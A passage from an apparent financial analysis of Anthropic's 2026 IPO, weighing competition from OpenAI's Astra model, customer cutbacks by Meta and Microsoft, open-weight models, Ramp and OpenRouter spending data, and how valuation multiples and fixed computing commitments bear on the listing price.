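Anthropic did not have to take OpenAI's customers to do this, because OpenAI was growing too. Businesses were finding new work for AI, and Anthropic won more of it. OpenAI could overtake Anthropic in the same way, without a single customer cancelling Claude. If OpenAI grew by 10% a month from $40 billion and Anthropic by 3% a month from $65 billion, OpenAI would be ahead in the eighth month. The difficulty of replacing a supplier protects Anthropic's existing revenue much more than its lead, and a price of up to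 $2 trillion assumed a great deal of further growth.

### Meta and the largest customers

Wang and colleagues also reported that Meta, one of Anthropic's largest customers, wanted to use Claude less as it built more of its own AI. The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude* reported a few weeks later that Microsoft also wanted to use Claude less.

凤凰网's *消息称Meta和微软要求员工减少使用Claude，多用自家AI节省成本* (2026), which relays that story, has the fullest figures. The number of Meta employees using Claude Code had fallen from about 60,000 earlier in the year to about 30,000. Meta had laid off around 10% of its staff in the spring, which would account for about 6,000 of that drop if those employees used the tool at the same rate as everyone else. Most of the other 24,000 had presumably moved to Meta's own tools. One of these, MetaCode, had more than 30,000 users inside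 the company.

Meta still spent more than $105 million on Claude Code in 28 days, or about $3,500 for each remaining user. That was about 2% of Anthropic's revenue, which averaged about $5.2 billion per 28 days in the third quarter. If the employees who stopped using it had been spending at the same rate, Anthropic had lost about the same amount of revenue per 28 days.

Microsoft expected to spend at least $1 billion a year on Anthropic's models for its own staff, but later cut that budget by more than a third. A cut of $350 million a year would be roughly half a per cent of Anthropic's July run rate. Microsoft kept selling Claude to its cloud customers.

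Estimates of how much Anthropic depends on such customers differ. 凤凰网 says two of them provided about 25% of revenue, while the *Wall Street Journal*, as cited by Patience, puts their share at around a fifth for the first half of the year. According to Sacra, no single customer exceeded 10% over the first nine months, and the five largest together made up about 25%. By Sacra's figures, two customers could not have provided 25% over those nine months.

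A rough estimate from Sacra's numbers also suggests that growth slowed most among the five largest customers. They provided 21% of revenue in the third quarter and 25% over the first nine months, which implies about 29% in the first half. If their share was similar in the first and second quarters, their spending rose only from about $3.4 billion in the second quarter to $3.6 billion in the third, while other customers' spending rose by about 60%.

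This only partly supports the worried investors. Large customers could cut back within months, which counts against the idea that they are slow to move. But Meta started moving employees to its own tools before Astra came out. *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (Wheatley, 2026) reported in July that Microsoft was already replacing both companies' models with its own to save money. A better Claude model would do little to change that decision, although a cheaper one might.

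### Cheaper models as a threat to both companies

Some investors told Reuters that open-weight models might be a bigger problem for Anthropic than OpenAI was. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so other companies can run it on their own computers or rent it out. Many of the strongest are Chinese, including Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. Others are American, including Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta published in October. Patience says that model can run on two Mac Studio desktop computers.

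These models put pressure on prices because a company that hosts one does not have to pay to develop it. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving tokens to customers, against revenue of about $16.3 billion. That is roughly 15 cents for each dollar of sales, and the rest had to cover research, staff and training new models. A host with the same running costs could charge 30 cents for work that Anthropic sold for a dollar and still take in twice what it spent running the model.

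Patience argues that open-weight models limit what the big companies can charge even if few businesses use them, because a business can show Anthropic a host's lower price and ask for a discount. OpenAI would face the same demands, so both companies could earn less from each job without either taking customers from the other.

Quality is the main objection. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) claims that the cheaper models "do just as well" for corporate buyers. This is too sweeping, because many businesses kept paying far more for Claude, and a mistake in a large program can cost more than a cheaper model saves. The claim is more plausible for routine work, and Clements's remark about the frontier suggests that most work is routine.

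Businesses may also hesitate to send data to a Chinese company, but they can use a Chinese model without doing so. According to Sacra, the American host Fireworks offers Kimi K3 on servers in the United States and promises to keep none of the customer's data. Anthropic had withdrawn the same promise for Fable in June. Cursor built its own model, Composer 2.5, on Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5, which let it do some of its users' programming work without buying tokens from Anthropic or OpenAI.

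So far the effect on Anthropic's total revenue looks modest. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimates that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without the cuts, revenue would have grown about 52% instead of 47%, so they explain little of the drop in growth from 144%. The effect may grow, because the 20% cut that came with Opus 5.5 applied for only nine days of the third quarter.

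It is also hard to tell which competitor caused a price cut. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to set its prices with Anthropic's margins in mind, now that the S-1 has made those margins public. In Anthropic's accounts, a price war between the two companies would look much like pressure from open-weight models.

### What would settle the disagreement

Worried and confident investors disagreed most about whether businesses that adopted Astra would spend less on Claude. The best evidence would be how much the same businesses spent on both companies before and after 3 September. If spending on Claude fell among those that adopted Astra and kept rising among similar businesses that did not, the worry was justified. Investors cannot tell from OpenAI's market share, because it rises whenever customers give OpenAI new work, even if they keep all their old work with Anthropic.

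They also disagreed about whether being a few months behind would do Anthropic lasting harm. The release of Opus 5.5, less than three weeks after Astra, provides a test. If customers who had moved work to Astra brought it back that autumn, the loss was temporary, as the confident investors expected. But a quick return would also show that customers switch easily, and that Anthropic would have to win them again with every new model.

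The important evidence about open-weight models is what businesses pay for work of a given quality, and whom they pay. If prices fell fastest for the jobs that open-weight models do well, and held up for harder work where Astra and Fable mainly compete with each other, the cheaper models were probably responsible. Profit margins alone are less useful. The ratio of Anthropic's revenue to its computing spending fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third, but the company attributed this mainly to $5 billion of computing power that it had rented at short notice and a high price.

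## What spending data show about customers moving to OpenAI

Ramp and OpenRouter publish data that bear on whether businesses that adopted Astra spent less on Claude. Ramp provides corporate cards and pays bills for American businesses, so it can see what its customers pay AI companies. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to many companies' models, so it can see which models developers choose and what they pay. Each company's data cover only part of Anthropic's sales.

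### How Ramp measures AI spending

The Ramp AI Index gives the percentage of businesses that paid a particular AI company for subscriptions or tokens each month. Ramp calculates it from the card payments and bills of more than 70,000 US businesses. Each paying business counts equally, whether it buys one Claude subscription or spends millions of dollars.

However, a few businesses do most of the spending. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian (2026), reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that the median business spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October, while the median among the top 1% was about $10,200. Fortune (2026) reported in September that this top 1% accounts for about 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses. If one of these businesses moved nearly all its work from Claude to Astra but kept a single Claude subscription, the index would not change.

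Many businesses were able to do that. In October, 44.8% of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for any AI at all. The first two figures add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of businesses paid both companies, which is at least 64% of Anthropic's customers on Ramp. These customers already had an account with OpenAI, although a company can pay for a few subscriptions without its security staff having approved OpenAI for confidential work.

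Ramp's sample also leans towards technology companies, because its card is popular in Silicon Valley, and it misses large enterprises that manage their spending through American Express or similar providers, as Сизов (2026) points out in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*. The index leaves out free AI tools and AI features inside other software, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). A business that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud pays Amazon, so Ramp probably does not recognise the payment as one to Anthropic.

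The enterprises missing from Ramp's data could favour either company. When Ramp first put Anthropic ahead, an OpenAI spokesperson responded that "we are driving enterprise transformation at scale", according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Ramp is most likely to miss large deals of that kind. But Anthropic also had very large customers, including Meta and Microsoft.

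To compare models, Ramp uses a second source, daily usage records from a product that businesses use to manage their token spending. This sample leans even further towards technology. Ramp gives growth rates for spending on each company but, as Сизов notes, declined to release the dollar amounts.

### How OpenRouter measures it

OpenRouter's customers can switch models with almost no work, so their choices reflect a change in preference sooner than those of a company with one approved supplier. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that businesses using platforms of this kind made up 5.8% of the businesses that paid for AI in June. Their median spending was $248 per employee, about 23 times that of the median AI buyer. About 83% of them used both OpenAI and Anthropic, calculated from Ramp's percentages.

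OpenRouter's public *LLM Rankings* page orders models by the number of tokens they process. Ranking them by spending can give a different order, because Claude's tokens tend to cost more. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026), an outside analysis, estimates that customers paid OpenAI $3.26 million for 1.28 trillion tokens on 26 August, or about $2.55 per million. They paid about $6.67 per million for Claude through one of Amazon's services. At those prices, Anthropic would take in almost 60% of the money even if OpenAI processed 65% of the two companies' tokens.

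OpenRouter is also small compared with Anthropic's business. Another Vantage estimate, which is undated, puts daily spending through OpenRouter at $4.28 million for Anthropic's own service and $3.13 million for two Amazon services that sell Claude. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $184 million a day in the third quarter, so OpenRouter would account for roughly 4% of it.

### The trend before Astra

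According to VentureBeat, Ramp first reported that Anthropic had passed OpenAI in April, with 34.4% of businesses paying Anthropic. Ramp's later figures show Anthropic passing OpenAI in May instead, with 41% of businesses paying Anthropic and just over 39% paying OpenAI. AI Directory reports that Anthropic gained 2.5 points in May, which implies 38.5% for April, about four points above Ramp's original figure. Ramp had evidently changed its sample or method, so the older numbers are not comparable with the later ones.

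The table shows the percentage of businesses paying each company in the later series. The September figures are calculated from the October figures and the monthly changes Kharazian gives.

| Month (2026) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 41 | 39.5 | 1.5 |
| June | 42.4 | 39.5 | 2.9 |
| July | 43.5 | 39.7 | 3.8 |
| August | 43.8 | 39.8 | 4.0 |
| September | 43.7 | 40.6 | 3.1 |
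| October | 44.8 | 40.6 | 4.2 |

Anthropic's lead grew every month until August, but over the summer, spending on OpenAI's models began to grow faster than spending on Anthropic's. The Japanese site TechFeed reported Ramp's figures before the third quarter had ended and weeks before Astra's release. They showed that businesses' API spending had risen 82% from the previous quarter for OpenAI and 76% for Anthropic. The two trends are compatible because Anthropic was signing up more new customers, many of them presumably small, while OpenAI's existing customers were increasing their use more quickly.

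Kharazian linked OpenAI's recovery to the growing number of developers choosing GPT-5.6 Sol and to disappointment with Fable 5, which he blamed on that model's price and data retention rule. Сизов thought this might be too simple, since Anthropic had built Fable for a narrower range of work than an ordinary chatbot. Revenue figures fit Kharazian's account of Sol, at least on timing. According to a *Financial Times* report that Willison summarised on 23 August, OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 35% in the quarter to date, after the launch of GPT-5.6 in July ended a sluggish start to the year.

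Percentages in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* suggest that Ramp's customers spent about one and a half times as much on Anthropic's models as on OpenAI's in July. For every $100 they spent on Anthropic's models, $11.40 went to Fable 5. Fable 5 brought in about 75% as much as Sol, so Sol brought in about $15.20. That was 23% of spending on OpenAI's models, which therefore came to about $66. If Anthropic had kept growing at 76% a quarter and OpenAI at 82%, OpenAI would have needed about three years to catch up.

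Median monthly spending among the heaviest 1% of users fell 9.7% in August, from $7,976 per employee to $7,205, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. This was partly because the average price of a million tokens had dropped 41% from its March peak, to 68 cents. The average fell because both companies had cut prices and customers were choosing cheaper models. Some businesses had made a cheaper model the default for all their staff.

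Summer holidays could explain some of the drop too. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that only 6.3% of businesses' weekly token use in the third quarter fell on a Sunday, close to the 6.5% for card purchases. Employees seem to start and supervise most AI work during office hours, so token use should fall in August, when many engineers are away.

One month of this measure is weak evidence, because the top 1% is a small group and Ramp revises its figures as late transactions arrive. Ramp first put July's spending at about $7,400, then raised it to nearly $8,000. Anthropic could also have had a weak August for reasons unrelated to Astra.

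### What changed in September

About two weeks after its release, Astra accounted for roughly 13% of businesses' AI spending, compared with 8% for Claude Fable. These figures appear to come from Ramp's model-level data, although *Astra两周抢走13%份额，Anthropic或提前发新模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI publication 机器之心, credits them to OpenRouter. The estimate for July supports Ramp as the source. If businesses spent $66 on OpenAI for every $100 on Anthropic, the $11.40 of that $100 that went to Fable was about 7% of the two companies' combined sales, close to its 8% share in September.

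Astra's 13% was a remarkable start for a model that most customers had been able to use for less than a fortnight. But the comparison covers only two models, and Anthropic earned most of its money from others. Ramp data in Wealth Professional's *Anthropic chases a record US$2 trillion debut on Wall Street* show that Opus 5 overtook Fable in business spending after launching in late July. If Opus was still ahead in mid-September, the two Claude lines together took more than 16% of spending. Sonnet and Haiku would raise Anthropic's share further, and Sol and OpenAI's cheaper models would raise OpenAI's above 13%.

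The July estimate also suggests that Astra did not take its share from Fable, which had about 7% before Astra and about 8% after. Fable might have grown more without the competition, especially as version 5.1 had just come out with cheaper caching and looser retention terms. Even so, most of the money spent on Astra must have come from Sol, Opus, other companies' models or new budgets. Anthropic lost only the money that would otherwise have gone to Opus or another Claude model.

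On OpenRouter, OpenAI's models drew more spending than Anthropic's for the first time in about two and a half years, according to PlayGround.ru's *GPT-6 Astra помогла OpenAI впервые за 2,5 года обойти Anthropic*. 机器之心 reproduces a weekly chart in which OpenAI rises to about 65% and Anthropic falls to about 35% in the first week of September. The chart's caption labels these as shares of tokens, while PlayGround.ru reports on spending. The size of OpenAI's lead in dollars is therefore uncertain, since Anthropic could be ahead on revenue even with 35% of the tokens.

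### How much of the shift Astra can explain

OpenAI had nearly caught up with Anthropic on OpenRouter before Astra came out. By Vantage's estimate, OpenAI's sales there on 26 August were $3.26 million, and the two Amazon services' sales totalled $3.24 million. Amazon also sells other companies' models, but most of its sales were probably Claude, given the price of around $6 per million tokens. Anthropic's own service came next in the ranking, so it earned at most about $1.5 million. OpenAI therefore had between 41% and 50% of the two companies' sales on OpenRouter a week before the launch, and a modest gain would have put it ahead.

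The timing of the 65% figure also makes it hard to credit Astra with the whole rise. Astra came out on a Thursday, and OpenAI first gave it only to selected organisations. If the chart's dates are right, few developers could have used it for more than a few days that week. Sol, which anyone could use, probably accounts for much of the rise.

Astra's price also makes the change look larger than it was. Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as Sol, so a customer who moved from Sol to Astra could raise OpenAI's share of spending without spending any less on Claude. Suppose a developer spends $150 a day on Claude and $100 on Sol, then moves half the Sol work to Astra. If the number of tokens stays the same, that half now costs $125 instead of $50. The developer's spending on OpenAI rises to $175, or from 40% of the total to 54%, while spending on Claude stays the same. Astra often needed fewer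 tokens than other models, so the real effect was probably smaller.

Ramp's index shows a clearer sign of Astra's influence. OpenAI's share of businesses rose by only about 0.2 percentage points from May to August, then by 0.8 points in September, or about 560 businesses in a sample of 70,000. Anthropic's share fell by 0.1 points. September was Astra's first month, and nothing else in Ramp's data for that month explains the jump as well, though OpenAI's summer price cuts may have helped.

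However, most of these businesses may not have left Anthropic. The share of businesses paying for any AI rose by 0.66 percentage points in September, so first-time buyers could account for most of OpenAI's gain. Others may have started paying for OpenAI while keeping Claude.

Astra probably sped up a recovery that Sol had begun. Customers quickly spent a good deal of money on Astra, and it may have brought OpenAI its best month on Ramp since the spring. There is little evidence in these figures that customers were abandoning Claude for it. But the index would not show the change if a business kept its Claude account and sent half as much work through it, and two weeks of model-level data are too little to rule that out.

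### October to early December

Token spending on Ramp changed very little in October, Astra's first full month. Kharazian reports that it grew by 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic. If businesses had been moving large amounts of work from Claude to Astra, spending on Claude should have fallen.

Spending on Claude by Ramp's customers rose slightly, even though Anthropic had just introduced the cheaper Opus 5.5. Customers who switched to the new model and used the same number of tokens would have spent less, so they were probably using Claude more. Anthropic also gained 1.1 points in the index, while OpenAI stayed at 40.6%. By this measure, Anthropic's loss of momentum in September lasted one month. Opus 5.5 may have been the reason for the recovery, but one month of data is not enough to establish that.

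AI spending as a whole rose by only 1.65% in October. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch article, reports growth of 1.5% across August and September, after 42% in July. The summary does not make clear what kind of spending its percentages cover, so they are less reliable than Ramp's own figures.

Businesses were still using more AI, but they were paying less per token. According to Kharazian, the average price of a million tokens fell 21% in a month. If that drop applied to all AI spending, a 1.65% rise in total spending would mean businesses used about 29% more tokens. Kharazian had warned in early October, in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (2026), that cheaper models threatened both companies' revenue growth.

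The top models, Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra, still took 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7% the month before. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, a smaller share than in the summer. Customer service and support had grown from 0.8% in June to 13.3%, and Kharazian thinks such work will suit cheaper and faster models. If he is right, the fastest-growing kind of AI work will add little to spending on Astra or Fable.

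SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, gained the most in the October index. The share of businesses paying it rose by 2.2 points, twice Anthropic's gain, to 6.3%. That was still far below the shares for OpenAI and Anthropic. Kharazian expects a three-way race that pushes prices down further.

OpenAI and Anthropic also seem to have grown at similar rates outside Ramp, since the ratio between their run rates was about the same in October as in July.

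OpenRouter was much less stable. Vantage's undated estimate probably comes from the autumn, because OpenAI's sales in it are about twice those of 26 August. OpenAI ranks first among the sellers at $6.66 million a day, but OpenAI and Anthropic are practically level when sales through Amazon and Microsoft are included. Claude comes to about $7.4 million a day with the two Amazon services, and OpenAI comes to about $7.2 million with Microsoft's Azure, even if all the Azure money went to OpenAI's models.

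By the end of November, Google had also become a close rival to Anthropic on OpenRouter. Google's models drew more spending than Anthropic's on 30 November, for the first time in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). Google had just launched Gemini 4 Neon. Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026) puts Google at 51.5% of the two companies' combined spending, up more than ten points in a week.

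This looks much like September, when a rival launched a model, developers tried it, and Anthropic lost first place within days. OpenRouter's users evidently follow new releases, as the worried investors expected businesses to do. But they can switch more easily than other customers, and a week of heavy use may include a lot of testing. Ramp's broader sample changed far less after Astra.

### Anthropic's third-quarter growth

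Anthropic's accounts cover all its customers, including the large enterprises that Ramp misses. Its S-1, published on 26 October, did not contain full third-quarter results, and some commentators suspected the company of hiding them. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely, because the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier and an S-1 has to meet strict standards. He used a revenue figure of $16.8 billion, or 45% growth, slightly below the 47% in the fuller results that followed in November.

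Mowshowitz reads this as a slowdown and a sign that Anthropic had struggled relative to OpenAI. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply a company's revenue by almost five in a year. The second quarter's 144% would multiply it by 35, which no company of Anthropic's size could keep up for long, so growth would have slowed whatever OpenAI released. Investors seem to have expected this. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's value on prediction markets fell by only about 4% on the news, which he attributes to people already knowing that its models had gone through a difficult period.

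Ramp had measured 76% growth for Anthropic before Astra, far above the company's own figure of 47%. Ramp's figure covered only API spending in the first part of the quarter. It also left out many of the largest customers, whose slow growth seems to have held Anthropic back. Ramp's data would have included little of the cutbacks at Meta and Microsoft.

Astra cannot explain most of the slowdown. To grow by 144% again, Anthropic would have needed about $28.2 billion in the third quarter, over $11 billion more than it took in. Astra was on sale for only 28 days of that quarter, and at Anthropic's average rate for the quarter, the company earned about $5.2 billion in 28 days. To account for the whole shortfall, Astra would have had to take away more than twice that amount.

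Astra may have had a smaller effect. If it had cost Anthropic a fifth of what it would otherwise have earned in those four weeks, the loss would have been about $1.3 billion. Without that loss, the quarter's growth would have been 58% instead of 47%. Even a fifth is probably too high, because spending on Claude changed little among Ramp's customers in October, when they had access to Astra all month.

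## Why a new model could affect the listing price

A loss of $1.3 billion in sales would hardly matter to a company that investors valued at more than $1 trillion. But people who buy shares in an IPO pay mainly for future profits. Astra could lower Anthropic's share price without taking many customers if it led investors to expect Anthropic to earn less from 2028 onward.

### How investors put a price on future profits

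In theory, a company is worth the sum of its future profits, discounted because investors have to wait for them and may never get them. To calculate the value today, an investor who wants a return of *r* a year divides each year's expected profit by (1 + *r*) to the power *n*, where *n* is the number of years away, and adds up the results.

When interest rates rise, investors want a higher return from shares because they could earn more from safe government bonds. If they want 8% a year, $100 of profit expected in ten years is worth $46 today. If they want 10%, it is worth $39, or 17% less. The same change lowers the value of $100 expected next year by less than 2%. Rising rates therefore reduce a company's value most when its profits are expected far in the future, as most of Anthropic's were.

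Nobody can forecast Anthropic's profits for 2036 with much confidence, so bankers forecast revenue for a nearer year and multiply it by a number, called the multiple, which they get from similar companies whose shares already trade. On 14 August, Wang (2026) reported in *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* that bankers and investors were doing this with Anthropic's projection for 2028. Her sources said it was unusual to look two years ahead. However, backers of the chipmaker Cerebras had done so before its IPO earlier in the year, and SpaceX's projections had gone out to 2029.

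Investors normally value an established company at a multiple of its profit, often measured as EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation). Anthropic was spending so much on growth that investors could learn little from its current EBITDA about what it might earn later. They were betting that its revenue would grow faster than its costs.

A revenue multiple therefore implies a profit forecast. If Anthropic's 2028 revenue is $195 billion, the midpoint of the projection, and its operating margin is 30%, its operating profit would be $58.5 billion. A valuation of $1.4 trillion would be about 24 times that profit. At a 20% margin, the same valuation would be about 36 times profit, a much more optimistic price.

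The listing price also depends heavily on which similar companies Anthropic is compared with. Wang names the software company Palantir, which traded at 53 times its expected 2026 revenue, and SpaceX and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, which both traded at 41.6 times. Anthropic's 2026 revenue would be about $53 billion if its fourth quarter matched the $80 billion run rate that Sacra estimates for the end of October. At 41.6 times that revenue, Anthropic would be worth $2.2 trillion. The $2 trillion that some investors had in mind was in line with this group, but these shares were some of the most expensive on the market, and a comparison with cheaper ones would have produced a lower price.

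### What a rival's model could do to the price

A better model from OpenAI could make investors expect less revenue from Anthropic or pay a lower multiple of the revenue they expect. A valuation of $1.4 trillion is about 7.2 times $195 billion, and the $2 trillion that some investors floated in September is about 10.3 times. The table shows how much value a 10% cut would remove. These figures illustrate the method and are not estimates of Astra's effect.

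| Change | Loss from $1.4 trillion | Loss from $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected 2028 revenue falls 10%, to $175.5 billion | $140 billion | $200 billion |
| Multiple falls 10% | $140 billion | $200 billion |
| Both | $266 billion | $380 billion |

Strictly speaking, bankers apply the multiple to enterprise value, which is the value of the shares plus debt minus cash. Anthropic had about $130 billion in cash, so the multiple in the first case would be closer to 6.5 and the loss would be a little under $130 billion.

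Anthropic would have to grow by about 91% a year to get from $53 billion in 2026 to the $195 billion it projects for 2028. If it grew by 82% a year instead, it would fall 10% short, so the forecast could drop by that much without a collapse in sales. Anthropic made the projection before Astra came out, so investors had reason to ask in September whether it still held.

The multiple depends on how much of its revenue investors expect Anthropic to keep as profit, and for how long. If OpenAI forces Anthropic to cut prices and the 2028 profit margin is 20% instead of 30%, an investor who still pays 24 times profit would value the company at about $930 billion rather than $1.4 trillion, a third less for the same revenue. Investors might also pay less for each dollar of profit if they think a rival could take the lead again every few months.

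A new Claude model would bring in little money before the IPO, so it would help the price mainly as evidence that Anthropic could still keep up. A release in late September would give investors in a November offering several weeks of customer spending to look at. If Anthropic waited until the roadshow, they would have test scores and early opinions, which are easier to dispute. A disappointing model would confirm the worried investors' fears shortly before they decided what to pay, while if Anthropic released nothing, it could still point to what it had in development.

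Most of the $140 billion in the illustration would be a paper loss for existing shareholders. Anthropic would lose only on the new shares it sold. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, expected the IPO to raise about $100 billion. At a price 10% lower, the same number of new shares would raise $90 billion. The $10 billion difference is still more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in the first half of 2026.

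### The case for putting profit first

Wang and colleagues reported that people at Anthropic were weighing new models against profitability, but not what each side argued or who was on it. The S-1 gives a good idea of the figures they had. This table combines numbers from the filing as reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic files S-1 paperwork for blockbuster AI IPO* (Parekh and Dotson, 2026).

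| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Operating loss | $2.1 billion | $0.69 billion |
| Net loss | $13 billion | $80.7 billion |
| Cash flow from operations | –$1.5 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | –159% | 10% |

The net loss includes $72.4 billion that involved no cash. Anthropic had raised money by issuing convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. As the company's valuation rose, the shares it would have to hand over became more valuable, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. Another $8.8 billion came from similar adjustments to agreements to buy notes, according to Parekh.

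Cash flow is more informative. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion, and it spent $482 million on buildings and equipment, leaving about $3.45 billion. It was not about to run out of money. By Parekh's figures, it had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, though Tully puts the balance at $122 billion.

The adjusted margin makes the company look somewhat more profitable than it is, because it leaves out the cost of the shares Anthropic gives its employees and of its non-cash donations to charity. Paying employees in shares is a cost to the other shareholders, who then own a smaller part of the company.

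Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, between April and June. Wang had reported in August that the company projected $559 million. In the third quarter, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. Sacra notes that about $2 billion of that quarter's costs were charges for matching employees' donations, and without them the company would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. But the adjusted margin, which excludes those charges, still fell from 19% to 15%. That would make the quarter difficult to explain to investors if Anthropic wanted to show steady progress towards profit.

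Anthropic could have improved its figures quickly by spending less on research. It spent about $8.9 billion on computing in the first half, of which at most $2.4 billion went to serving customers and at least $6.5 billion to research, training and other uses. Cutting that $6.5 billion by a quarter would have saved about $1.6 billion and turned the half-year's operating loss into a profit of roughly $0.9 billion.

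The valuation method suggests that cutting research would often cost shareholders more than it saved. At 7.2 times revenue, investors would pay $14 billion for each extra 1% of expected 2028 revenue. If a cut that saved $1.6 billion lowered the forecast by even 1%, shareholders would lose far more than they gained.

However, an early profit would also be evidence that Anthropic could keep more of its revenue as profit later. If that persuaded investors to pay 7.3 times 2028 revenue instead of 7.2, the company would be worth almost $20 billion more. Supporters of an early profit and supporters of another release could both argue that their choice would raise the listing price. To choose between them, they would need to know whether doubts about Anthropic's lead or its profits were holding investors back. In September some investors were worried about its lead, and rising rates gave them reason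 to worry about its profits too.

### Whether a launch helps or hurts margins

Anthropic pays to train a model before earning anything from it, and training costs the same whether one customer uses the model or a million do. Serving the model adds a further cost with each use. A company can therefore make a good profit on every token it sells and still lose money overall.

Anthropic was close to that position in the first half. Serving customers cost it about 15% of its sales, which matches the 85% margin in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Kahn's figure of $9.7 billion for research computing probably includes researchers' pay and other costs, because Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on all its computing.

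At an 85% margin, a model that cost $2 billion to train would recover that cost after about $2.35 billion in sales that Anthropic would not otherwise have made. If a customer moves from an old Claude model to the new one at the same price, their spending doesn't count toward that total unless they would otherwise have left for Astra.

Lower prices make this harder. The 40% saving that Anthropic advertised for Opus 5.5 implies that, besides the price cut, the model used about a quarter fewer tokens. Suppose a job used to bring in $1.00 and cost 15 cents to serve, leaving 85 cents. It would now bring in 60 cents, cost about 11 cents and leave 49 cents. Anthropic would have to sell about 74% more jobs to make the same gross profit, or fewer than that if Opus 5.5 also cost less to run per token.

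Some evidence suggests that margins can improve while a company keeps releasing models. According to Parekh, Anthropic's spending on computing fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. It kept releasing models throughout that period. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, revenue grew by 1,368% and computing costs by 300%.

In the third quarter, however, computing costs rose to about 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic released three notable models in those months: Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. But it mainly blamed the lower margin on expensive short-term computing, which made up about half of its computing bill for the quarter. Anthropic may have needed the extra capacity to serve customers, which would mean strong demand raised costs in the short run, or to train the new models. The published figures do not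 separate the two uses.

If the model under discussion was Opus 5.5, which came out four days after the Reuters report, Anthropic had already paid for nearly all of its training. Cancelling the launch would have saved only the cost of serving the model, and Anthropic would have lost the income from it. A debate about profitability makes more sense for models that Anthropic had yet to train, and for how much computing to set aside for them.

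### Computing that Anthropic has agreed to buy

Anthropic had much less control over its future computing bill than over its release schedule. Parekh and Mowshowitz both count roughly $800 billion in contracts it had signed with suppliers. These include about $161 billion in five-year leases for Google's AI chips, arranged through the chip company Broadcom, and about $115 billion for Google's cloud.

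Other totals are lower. Kahn counts at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and up to $750 billion if leased chips are included, while Tully adds up seven contracts to get $630 billion. The company did not publish a total in October. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, found that the sentence about total commitments had a blank where the number should be.

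An $800 billion bill is about four times the revenue Anthropic projected for 2028. Anthropic's cash would cover about a sixth of the bill, and the cash plus $100 billion from the IPO would cover less than a third. Customers will have to pay for most of the rest.

Tully reports that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70%, or $441 billion, of the $630 billion he counted. He also notes that the company has begun to buy some chips itself for data centres that other companies run. Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, so Anthropic's equipment spending will probably rise from the low level that made its first-half cash flow look so healthy.

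Fixed costs make profit fall by a larger percentage than revenue. In the earlier example, Anthropic makes $58.5 billion on 2028 revenue of $195 billion, so its costs are $136.5 billion. If revenue comes in 10% lower and Anthropic cannot cut any costs, its profit falls by a third, to $39 billion. At 24 times profit, the company loses about $470 billion in value, rather than $140 billion. Anthropic could cut some costs in practice, so $470 billion is an upper limit for this example, but the simple revenue calculation may still understate what investors had to fear from a strong rival.

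The contracts also weaken the argument for holding back new models. Once Anthropic has to pay for computing whether or not it uses it, the worst outcome is idle machines. In a passage of the S-1 that Kahn quotes, the company acknowledged that "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments. It would struggle to do that for long with models that customers consider second best. But someone who favoured profit could reply that Anthropic should sign no more such contracts until it has filled its existing capacity.

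### What Anthropic told investors about competition

According to Dotson, Anthropic stated in the S-1 that its success depends "in large part" on continuing to develop "the most advanced and capable AI models". This fits the worried investors' view that losing the lead would do real harm, but is harder to reconcile with the idea that most customers do not need the best model.

Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or using its AI to develop better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. If he is right, a new model is both a product to sell and a tool for making the next one. A year of lower research spending could then harm Anthropic beyond one missed release, because each later model would start from a weaker base. Investors would find a model's contribution to later ones hard to value, because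 those models do not exist yet.

Anthropic also warned that it might have to reduce token prices and that it expected its revenue growth to slow. In a passage Nolan quotes, it told investors that "our losses will continue" as it invested in growth.

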